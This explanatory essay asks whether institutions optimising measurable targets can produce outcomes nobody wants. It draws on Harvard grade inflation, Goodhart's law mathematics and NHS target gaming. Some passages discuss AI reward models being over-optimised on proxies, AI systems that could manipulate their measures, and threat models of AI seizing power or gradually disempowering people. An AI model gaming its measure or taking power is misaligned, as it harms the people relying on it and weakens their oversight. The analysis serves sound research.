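# Whether institutions that optimise measurable goals can produce outcomes no participant wants

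## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Governments, firms and universities steer much of their work by numbers. A health ministry tracks waiting times, a firm tracks profit, and a university tracks grades and league tables. This makes sense because what people want from these institutions, such as health or education, is hard to observe, while numbers are easy to compare from year to year. Economists and social scientists first argued, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now also argue, that steering by numbers can lead an institution to a result nobody involved wants, even though each person chose sensibly along the way.

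Grade inflation at Harvard is an everyday example. According to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*, A's made up 20% of undergraduate grades there in 2005, 40% in 2015 and 60% in 2025. Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026) lists causes identified by a Harvard report. Professors did not want to look more demanding than their colleagues. Students had become more litigious. The college expected teachers to support students under stress, and requirements slipped. Each of these is a reason for a teacher to give one more A. No single extra A does noticeable harm, but together they led employers and graduate schools to tell the university that its transcripts no longer gave them useful information. College News' *Harvard Faculty Votes to Cap A’s, Tackles Grade Inflation Crisis* reports that Joshua Greene, a member of the grading committee, argued that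 students were also harmed, because a perfect average within reach of so many deters them from taking courses that might spoil it. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, reports that the share of A's in philosophy courses rose from 30% to 66% in ten years, and fears that grades would have become meaningless had the trend continued. The grading committee called the problem one of collective action: "everyone saw it, but no one faculty member could fix it alone." In May 2026 the faculty voted by 458 to 201 to cap A's at 20% of each class plus four, starting in autumn 2027.

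The claim is that institutions that optimise measures can produce outcomes that no participant wants, and that human disempowerment could be one of them. Disempowerment means that people lose the practical ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even where they keep their formal rights. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term in a similar sense in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and fear that AI will disempower people by replacing them step by step in the economy, culture and the state. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls disempowerment "the rational outcome of institutional optimization". "Rational" here has to mean locally rational, that is, best for the person deciding, given their own incentives and what everyone else is doing. Choices can all be rational in this sense and still add up to an outcome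 that nobody wants.

The two parts need separate support. Grades could be a perfect instance of the first, and the second could still be false.

### What "no participant wants it" can mean

The phrase covers four different claims, and it is easy to argue for one of them and conclude another:

1. Nobody intended the outcome.
2. Most participants dislike it.
3. Every participant ranks it below some other outcome that is available.
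4. Every participant would still choose to leave it after counting what the change itself would cost.

Bakers and customers may be quite content with the price of bread even though nobody intends it. Similarly, if Sahoo is right that disempowerment would require no malice, then nobody need intend it, but that leaves open whether anybody would like the result.

The difference between most participants and all of them matters just as much. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students that used real incentives to estimate what TikTok and Instagram are worth to them. The standard calculation, which takes everyone else's use as given, showed that the platforms made the students better off. The result turned negative once the economists also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use. They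 call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a commentary on the research, reports that 57% of the students preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. The same economists also surveyed buyers of luxury goods. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute reports in a summary, also titled *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would rather live in a world without any of them. These shares are strikingly high for things people chose to use or buy, but they are far from everyone, and 44% is not a majority.

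A little notation makes the two stricter claims exact. Let *u<sub>i</sub>(x)* be the value that participant *i* puts on the present outcome *x*, let *u<sub>i</sub>(y)* be the value of an alternative *y*, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be what the move from *x* to *y* would cost that participant in money, effort or risk. The present outcome is unanimously worse if

*u<sub>i</sub>(y) > u<sub>i</sub>(x)* for every *i*.

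Economists say that *y* Pareto-dominates *x*. Everyone would choose to leave if

*u<sub>i</sub>(y) − c<sub>i</sub> > u<sub>i</sub>(x)* for every *i*.

Suppose three people would each gain 3 from the alternative, but moving to it would cost them 1, 1 and 4. All three rank the alternative above their current situation, but the person facing the cost of 4 will oppose the move. If the other two pay her 1 each, all three end up 1 ahead. If the total cost were greater than the total gain, no payments could leave all three better off, and staying put would be a reasonable collective decision about a bad situation.

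The alternative also has to be available, meaning that some combination of choices open to the participants would bring it about. Everyone might prefer a world in which teachers could directly observe what a student understands, but that preference isn't evidence against existing institutions, because no choice open to the participants would produce that world.

Only the two stricter claims match the words "no participant wants". If nobody intended an outcome, some people may still welcome it, and if most people dislike it, the rest may want it. Harvard's grades do not clearly pass either test. Nearly a third of the teachers who voted opposed the cap, and College News cites a student survey in which 85% were against it. A student may oppose the cap even though she thinks grade inflation is bad, because she doesn't want to be in the first class that gets fewer A's. But the survey result is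 equally consistent with students simply enjoying easy A's, so even if everyone saw the problem, it doesn't follow that everyone wanted to end it.

An outcome that enriches a few participants does not count as one that no participant wants, however bad it is for the rest. If a factory poisons a river and its owners profit, the owners want the arrangement to continue. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets apart the case in which a group of people use AI systems to seize power and disempower everybody else. That catastrophe might be more likely or worse than one that no participant wants, but the people who seized power would want it.

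Bales also distinguishes three forms that disempowerment might take. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions are also useful for slower routes to disempowerment. Nearly everyone would plausibly rank incapacitation below the alternatives. This is harder to establish for disenfranchisement, because someone who lives comfortably and never cared much about politics might accept it. One unusual person who accepts it would not defeat the argument, but anyone making the argument has to show that nearly everyone would object, and a whole class of contented shareholders would be too large an exception to dismiss.

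### How an institution without a mind can optimise

An institution is an organisation or set of rules that makes decisions through many people, such as a ministry, firm, market or university. It has no mind of its own, and the claim does not require one. To optimise is to repeatedly choose whatever raises a given score, and an institution can do this in two ways. Its rules may tie pay, promotion or budgets to the score, so that the people inside raise it whatever they think of the overall result. Or institutions with higher scores may survive, grow or be imitated while others shrink. This kind of selection can spread a policy even if nobody in the surviving institutions believes in it. Kulveit and colleagues rely on selection when they predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will give way to those who do not.

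Whatever an institution does, an observer can invent a score that it was raising. "Optimise" therefore describes something real only if we can name the score beforehand and behaviour shifts when the score changes. A school would meet this test if it chased attendance while the ministry paid for attendance, and exam results once the ministry paid for those. Harvard is a weak example by this standard. Its grades moved in one direction for twenty years, but the pressures on its teachers (reputation, complaints, students in difficulty) do not combine into a single score that anyone was raising. The students are the clearest optimisers, because they had a grade average to protect.

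An institution's goal here means what the people concerned want from it, whether or not anyone can measure that. A measure is the number they use in place of the goal, and it becomes a target once somebody attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to it. At Harvard, the goal is roughly that students learn and that outsiders can tell how well they did. The grade is the measure, and it is a target because jobs, honours and graduate places depend on it.

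This assumes that there is one goal, but there are often several. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that people want education to produce satisfied lives, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens, and that these aims often conflict. No measure can follow all of them. Where participants disagree about the goal, one group may see a result as a failure while another sees it as a success, which makes it harder to defend the claim that nobody wants it.

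In an equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own choice. An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the person making it. Every generous A has an externality, because it pleases the student and spares the teacher an argument but makes all other A's slightly less informative. If only one teacher becomes strict, that teacher gets the complaints and transcripts stay about as uninformative as before. Universities face a similar problem with one another. According to Reason, Princeton adopted a grade cap in 2004 and dropped it a decade later, after critics said it put Princeton's students at a disadvantage in competing for jobs and graduate places. By 2024–25, two thirds of undergraduate grades there were in the A range. An equilibrium need not be bad, however, since everyone driving on the same side of the road is also an equilibrium.

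### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known statement about targets comes from monetary policy. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England at the time, recalls that central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart first stated his law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia later published. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* preserves the wording: a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use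 it for control. Goodhart intended a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, not a theory. Donald Campbell, a social scientist, arrived independently at a parallel law, and Manheim thinks Campbell got there first. Campbell's law says that the more people use a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, generalised Goodhart's remark to "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities, supplied the sentence that people now usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

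Goodhart wrote "tend to" when he stated his law, but Hoskin's and Strathern's later versions allow no exceptions. Taken literally, those versions are too strong. Manheim credits the use of measures with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education, which would be odd if every target became worthless on adoption. The defensible version is that a measure tends to lose its connection with the goal once people use it as a target. How quickly and completely this happens depends on the case. Goodhart later added that the authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by others, to claim success. This can give the people best placed to notice a failure a reason to ignore it.

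### Two families of argument

In Goodhart-style arguments, there is one score and one goal, and pushing up the score stops serving the goal. In collective action arguments, several decision-makers each make a locally rational choice, and the outcome is worse for all of them. Many real cases involve both problems, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

Manheim mentions dietary fat, which people once treated as simply bad. Trans fats are harmful, but polyunsaturated fats seem to be good for health. A man who lives alone and cuts his total fat intake as far as he can will cut both kinds, so his health may not improve even though his measure does. Nobody else's choices contribute to this problem, and he can stop as soon as he learns about it.

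Social media show the reverse, a trap that does not depend on a faulty measure, though the companies that run the platforms may well be maximising one. A student who joins TikTok because her friends are there may be pursuing exactly what she wants, which is not to be left out. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, users value TikTok 33% more, and Instagram 24% more, when their peers are on the site. The trap arises because each person who joins makes things worse for those who stay away.

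The two families also call for different remedies. Harvard's cap binds all its teachers at once, so it addresses their collective action problem. It does not make an A a better measure of learning, and in some courses it could make it a worse one. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) reports that performance-based courses are moving from "vibes-based" grading to more concrete criteria, while some consider dropping letter grades. Concrete criteria are easier to defend when a teacher has to ration A's, but they may not capture what is good about a performance, which is the concern Goodhart's law raises.

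The most troubling cases of institutions producing outcomes no participant wants combine a bad measure with a collective action problem. A lone decision-maker who notices a bad measure can correct it, and a collective action problem can arise without any measure. The combination is harder to escape because each participant would lose by being the first to ignore the measure, even though they all know it no longer tracks the goal. Disempowerment would add another difficulty, because participants would lose the authority they need to fix the problem. Harvard's teachers, by contrast, could vote to change their grading because they still had the authority to make the vote count.

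## How a measure comes apart from the goal when it is maximised

As the dietary fat example showed, a measure can diverge from its goal even when one person makes all the choices and nobody cheats. The mathematics of such simple cases matters for institutions because some measures become useless or harmful when people try to maximise them, while others only bring less improvement than expected.

### Four mechanisms

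*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Suppose a ministry wants schools to teach well and measures teaching by exam results.

In the *regressional* variant, the ministry picks the ten schools with the best results and expects ten excellent schools, but it gets good schools that also had a lucky year. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever pushed the score above what the school deserved. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable because no measure is exact, but it is easy to allow for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of evidence, which here means marking down high scores by the right amount.

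In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. Exam results may track learning among schools with a normal timetable, but the school with the highest results may have achieved them by teaching only past papers. Sometimes the ministry has fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curved relationship, and the error was too small to notice at ordinary scores. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Careful testing in light winds would not reveal this, so *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

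In the *causal* variant, the ministry's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both tests may rise, but a pupil's score on one now predicts their score on the other less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for reward models, which are AI models that score other models' answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a system that picks answers for their length gets long answers that lack the information.

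In the *adversarial* variant, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals, for instance by altering marks. Explaining this gaming requires describing their incentives. Noise, extremes and broken causal links would cause problems for the ministry even if everyone it dealt with were honest.

### Ordinary noise

Let *G* be the goal, *E* the error and *M* the measure, with

*M = G + E*.

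Suppose *G* and *E* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the score is *m*, the expected goal is *m*/2, because the two parts have the same distribution and count equally towards the score. A score of 4 therefore means an expected goal of 2. Anyone who took the score at face value would have expected 4, but 2 is still well above the average of 0, and a score of 6 would raise the expected goal to 3.

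The even split comes from the shape of the bell curve. Extreme values become rare so quickly that two moderately unusual values are more likely than one very unusual value. For a score of 4, a goal value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a goal value of 0 with an error of 4.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the goal is normal as before, but the error now has the density

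*f(e) = (2/π) / (1 + e²)²*.

This error also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the correlation between measure and goal is the same in both cases, about 0.71. The expected goal at each score is nonetheless very different:

| Score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
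| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed measure, the expected outcome improves up to a score of 3, and at a score of 2 it is better than with the other measure. Above 3, the expected outcome gets worse as the score rises, and by 20 almost all of the gain is lost. This happens because large errors are common enough that a single one is the most likely explanation of a very high score. At a score of 10, a goal of 0 with an error of 10 is roughly 18,000 times as probable as a goal of 5 with an error of 5. Someone who knew only the correlation between the measure and the goal could not tell which of the two measures they had.

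*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It models optimisation as keeping only the options that score above a bar and then raising the bar. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail falls faster than any exponential, the expected value of the goal grows without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of the goal returns to its average, which is no better than choosing at random.

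*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same model, points out that if the error is independent of the goal, choosing among options that score above a bar never gives a worse expected result than choosing at random. This is because a better option needs less luck to clear the bar. Independent error, however extreme, can therefore waste all the effort that goes into raising a score, but that effort can make the expected result worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal in some way.

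### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how measure and goal correlate within the top share *α* of options by score, for example the top 1%, as *α* shrinks. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation goes to zero and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative. They also describe an "infinite" case, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

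These results assume that error and goal are independent, except in the infinite case. When both are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero as the measure rises, but extremely slowly. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises to a plateau. With the same goal and a power-law error, whose probability density falls as a fixed power of its size, the correlation turns negative, and the expected goal rises and then falls back to its average.

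Independent noise can produce a negative correlation between goal and score among the options that clear a bar. Suppose the score is the goal value plus an error, the bar is 10, and the error's density falls with the fifth power of its size. Errors that clear a threshold then exceed it by a third of the threshold on average. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to clear the bar, and the average score of such options that do is 13.3. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9. If it clears the bar, its error averages 12 and its score averages 13, which is lower than the average for the worse option.

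El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when a measure has thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than about the top half of options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures in public administration come close to. These limits depend on the thick tail. By their rough formula for normal errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until selection is as strict as about one option in 50 billion.

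Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that measures usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, and that this is nothing like random noise. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would indicate very little in a world with more artificial faces than real ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct their infinite case by dropping the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. The error still averages zero at every value of the goal, but extreme errors are most likely where the goal is worst, so increasingly high scores come from increasingly bad options. They also simulate a recommender system, which chooses what a user sees next, with a user whose tastes drift towards what the system has already shown. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of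 the system, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score reaches only 986 on the goal, although another version reaches 56,539. They do not present this toy model as strong evidence about real platforms, but it shows how an apparently good measure can select a terrible option.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence in two settings. In the first, goal and error are both normal but may be correlated. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance (how far they move together), the expected goal at a high bar *m* is approximately

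*m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)*.

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the familiar *m*/2. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without this assumption it can be negative. For example, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5 give −1/4, so the goal gets worse as the score rises. In that case the measure and the goal were negatively correlated from the start, and anyone who checked would have rejected the measure. When everything is normally distributed, a measure that follows the goal in ordinary cases also follows it in extreme ones. But assuming normality excludes the extremal variant from the outset, so this result is reassuring only if the real distributions are normal.

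In the second setting, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. As the bar *m* rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *b* now describes how quickly the error's tail thins out. Doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to a quarter if *b* is 3 and to a sixteenth if *b* is 5. A thinner tail therefore makes the expected goal fall faster. This is the reverse of what the independent cases would lead us to expect, so how the error depends on the goal can matter as much as how thick its tail is.

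Majka and El-Mhamdi also revise the vocabulary. They speak of no Goodhart effect if the correlation stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum. The effect is benign if the correlation vanishes but the expected goal still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The same situation can therefore have different names in the two papers:

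| Goal and error | Expected goal as the bar rises | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak, very slowly | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Reaches a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Error's tail thickest where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

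The third row needs the most care, because a claim that over-optimising leads to "strong Goodhart" may mean either that people will waste their effort or that they will reach the worst possible result.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure with no noise can still fail if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can describe only some of them to a machine that optimises on her behalf. Each feature has a minimum level, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The paper's first theorem states that if the process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could still raise its score by reducing an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase a measured one.

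The theorem does not show that the result is harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal". An office that measures casework but not the upkeep of its ornamental fountain will end up with a dry fountain, which may be acceptable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit, whichever features the measure includes. Roughly, any change to the world must become either impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Given some technical assumptions about how the features combine, the first condition holds if, for example, each further unit of a feature adds less value relative to the resources it uses.

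Suppose an office divides 100 staff hours a week between measured work, such as closing cases, and unmeasured work, such as checking whether the decisions were right. Let the value of the office's work be the square root of measured hours times unmeasured hours, so that each kind of work is worth little without the other.

| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
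| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 95 | 5 | about 22 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The measure doubles from the first row to the last, while the value falls to zero. Moving the first 30 hours lowers the value by only 10 points, but moving the last 5 lowers it by about 22. At 80/20, a manager could point to a 60% rise in output and dismiss any complaints as early problems that would pass.

If the office had started at 20/80, where the value is also 40, each hour moved to measured work would have raised both the measure and the value until the split was even. A manager who saw the two rising together in the office's records and expected this to continue would have kept moving hours past the even split, where the value is highest. So a measure can be a good guide for years and then become a bad one, even if neither its definition nor what people want has changed.

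The result in this example depends on its conditions. If a rule guarantees 20 hours for unmeasured work, the value never drops below 40. If measured work can replace unmeasured work, the best split may be 100/0. For example, if the value is measured hours plus half of unmeasured hours, that split gives 100, while an even split gives 75. Applying the theorem to a real institution therefore requires arguing that measured work cannot replace the omitted work and that nothing else protects the omitted work.

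A measure can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can wait in a common state with a reward of 0, stay at a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per period, or try to reach a final state. If the final state has a large reward but is rarely reached, and the measure gives even slight credit for the stepping stone, the agent scores best by staying at the stepping stone forever. Its true reward is then −1 per period, which is worse than the 0 it would get by waiting. A charity that counts fundraising as an achievement in itself runs the same risk, even if its measure also gives full credit for the people it helps.

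### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

These results make Goodhart's law conditional. Whether a measure diverges from its goal, and whether the divergence does harm, depends on the tails of the distributions, what the measure omits, how errors relate to the goal and how hard people optimise the measure. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down what people really want as a mathematical function, so nobody can know the distribution of the error. Avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely because human preferences are complex and the error can grow in so many directions. They conclude that the harmful regime is a plausible default, that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, and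 that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise. If the argument works, it would seem to apply to a ministry's targets as well.

The step from thick tails to harm is too quick. If the goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and the score adds an independent normal error with a variance of 4, the error has the thicker tail, yet the expected goal still rises by a fifth of a point for every point of score. Even an error with a power-law tail, as long as it is independent, only brings the expected goal back to its average at high scores. Maier and colleagues' argument from omission is stronger, since an objective for a general-purpose system will certainly leave out things that people value. But the case for harm then depends on the conditions in the omission theorem, and not knowing what the tails look like doesn't show that those conditions hold.

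People can sometimes observe what they cannot write down. A doctor who has no formula for good care can still recognise a neglected patient, and an inspector can visit the ten hospitals with the highest scores. To study the tails directly in reward models, Kwa and colleagues used one reward model to score 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores were approximately normal, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only small gains. One test on random text was ambiguous. Light tails in the scores suggest, but do not prove, light tails in the errors, so these results are some evidence about errors that were supposed to be unobservable.

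The pessimists are right, however, that evidence of this kind comes from conditions that have already occurred. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against extrapolating its findings to systems that can manipulate the measure, which the models it studied could not do. Even without manipulation, the point at which the measure and the goal diverge can shift enormously for reasons that are hard to see. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, they diverge when one selects about the top one in 256. In another, with the same amount of noise and the same tail on the error, they diverge at about one in four million. The two examples differ only in how the goal itself is distributed, which is what an institution is least likely to know. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice, and until somebody does it for public services or firms,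 nobody can use the theorems to work out how much optimisation is safe.

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, but it is hard to know where to stop if we cannot say where the breaking point is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a method that doesn't require knowing this. A person picks the features that currently matter most to her, lets the machine improve them a little, looks at the result and revises the measure. They prove that each step is an improvement if the machine does not waste resources and moves slowly compared with the revisions. She must also be able to see the omitted features and keep the power to change the measure.

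How demanding this is depends on how fast the process moves. Suppose the office with 100 staff hours starts at 50/50 and moves five hours a month into measured work. A reviewer who came after three months would find a 65/35 split and a loss of about 2 points out of 50, which is easy to overlook. An annual reviewer would arrive two months after the unmeasured work had stopped.

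## How people respond to targets, and what public services show

In the office with 100 staff hours, a manager moved the hours around and nobody resisted. When a ministry measures the work of a school or hospital, the staff still decide where much of their effort goes, and they pay attention to what the ministry rewards. Economists have a standard model of how staff respond, and evidence from health services, schools and safety programmes shows where it holds and where it doesn't.

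### When rewarding one task weakens another

Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this dispute as an example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and their model shows the conditions under which the opponents are right.

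Suppose a teacher puts an amount of work *t*<sub>1</sub> into what the test covers and *t*<sub>2</sub> into everything else. Work has a private cost *C* to her, in time and tiredness. Her employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *a* for each unit of tested work, and cannot measure the rest. She adds work of each kind until a little more of it would cost her as much as it pays:

*C*<sub>1</sub> = *a* and *C*<sub>2</sub> = 0,

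where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the costs to her of slightly more tested and untested work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point, so she does some of both even without a bonus. When the bonus rises, she does more tested work. That leaves her more tired, so her last hour of untested work now costs her more than she gets out of it, and she drops it.

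To put numbers on this, let her cost be

*C* = ½*t*<sub>1</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>2</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> − 3(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>).

The third term makes each kind of work more tiring the more she does of the other, and the last term is her enjoyment. With no bonus, she does 2 hours of each. Each unit of bonus adds 1⅓ hours of tested work and removes ⅔ of an hour of untested work, so with a bonus of 3 she does 6 hours of tested work and no untested work. Her total rises from 4 hours to 6, so an employer who looked only at effort or test scores would consider the bonus a great success.

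Whether it is a success depends on what the two kinds of work are worth. If an hour of tested work is worth 1 and an hour of untested work is worth 2, her teaching was worth 6 before the bonus and is worth 6 after it. She works two more hours for nothing. In general, the best bonus is

*a* = (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>²/*C*<sub>22</sub>)).

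Here *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of a little more tested and untested work. *C*<sub>12</sub> measures how much harder doing one kind makes it to do more of the other, and *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> measure how quickly each kind gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The top line is the value of tested work minus the value of the untested work it displaces. The bottom line allows for luck, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the test and *r* is how much the teacher dislikes risk. The noisier the test, the smaller the best bonus. In the example, with a perfectly reliable test, the best bonus is *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>/2. If tested work is worth 1, this is ½ when untested work is also worth 1, and zero when untested work is worth 2.

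Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful he is. The more hours he spends on speed, the fewer he has for care. For a fixed price, the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his hours into speed, and a job done with no care is worthless. The fixed price is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

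These results hold only if people do worthwhile work without a bonus and the tasks compete for their effort. If teaching the basics makes it easier to teach the rest, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative, and the best bonus is larger than it would be for the tested work alone. If staff have slack, or spend time on things that they value more than the public does, a target may do very little harm. Finding out which situation a school or hospital is in takes evidence from outside the model.

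### Distortion is different from noise

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is the part of the measure that the worker can't control, such as a flu outbreak that lowers a school's attendance. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what advances the goal. The two can vary separately, so even a perfectly precise measure can be badly distorted.

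Distortion can be pictured as the angle between two arrows, one representing how much each action raises the goal and the other how much each action raises the measure. If the arrows point the same way, there is no distortion, whatever their lengths. In a simple version of the model, where people don't mind risk and the cost of each action rises with the square of its level, the best contract achieves a share of the largest possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle.

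Suppose drill and deeper teaching are equally valuable. Rewarding teachers for scores on a test that responds only to drill achieves half of the possible gain. If the test responds half as much to deeper teaching as to drill, the share rises to 90%, so even a partial improvement to a test can help a lot. But if the test responds only to drill, and teachers can raise scores just as easily and by as much by altering answers, the share drops from half to a quarter, because the reward now also encourages work that has no value.

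A measure that looks excellent in old data can fail in use. A test is more likely to fail the more it allows people to raise scores without raising learning. We can't judge this risk from the old correlation, because hardly anyone raised scores that way while nothing depended on them.

According to *misaligned agents* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers, rewarding badly measured work more would worsen both the gaming and the misallocation. The best contracts put more weight on what an organisation measures well, which biases managers' decisions towards it. The paper proposes offsetting this bias through the choice of manager, which at least doesn't require a better measure.

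### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) is the best-documented case, partly because the targets had serious consequences and partly because Scotland did not use them. From 2001 the government gave every English hospital organisation an annual star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which mattered most. It published the ratings, and managers with poor ones could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror".

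Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70% within the year. This improvement came after the consequences changed but the target did not, which suggests that the ambulance services were optimising the rating.

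Some ambulance services and hospitals gamed their targets. A health inspectorate found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In unaltered records, the number of responses fell gradually beyond the most common response times, but in altered records it jumped just before eight minutes, with very few responses just after. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which also kept the ambulances from other calls. Under another target, patients were not supposed to wait more than 12 hours on a trolley for a bed, and one response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been.

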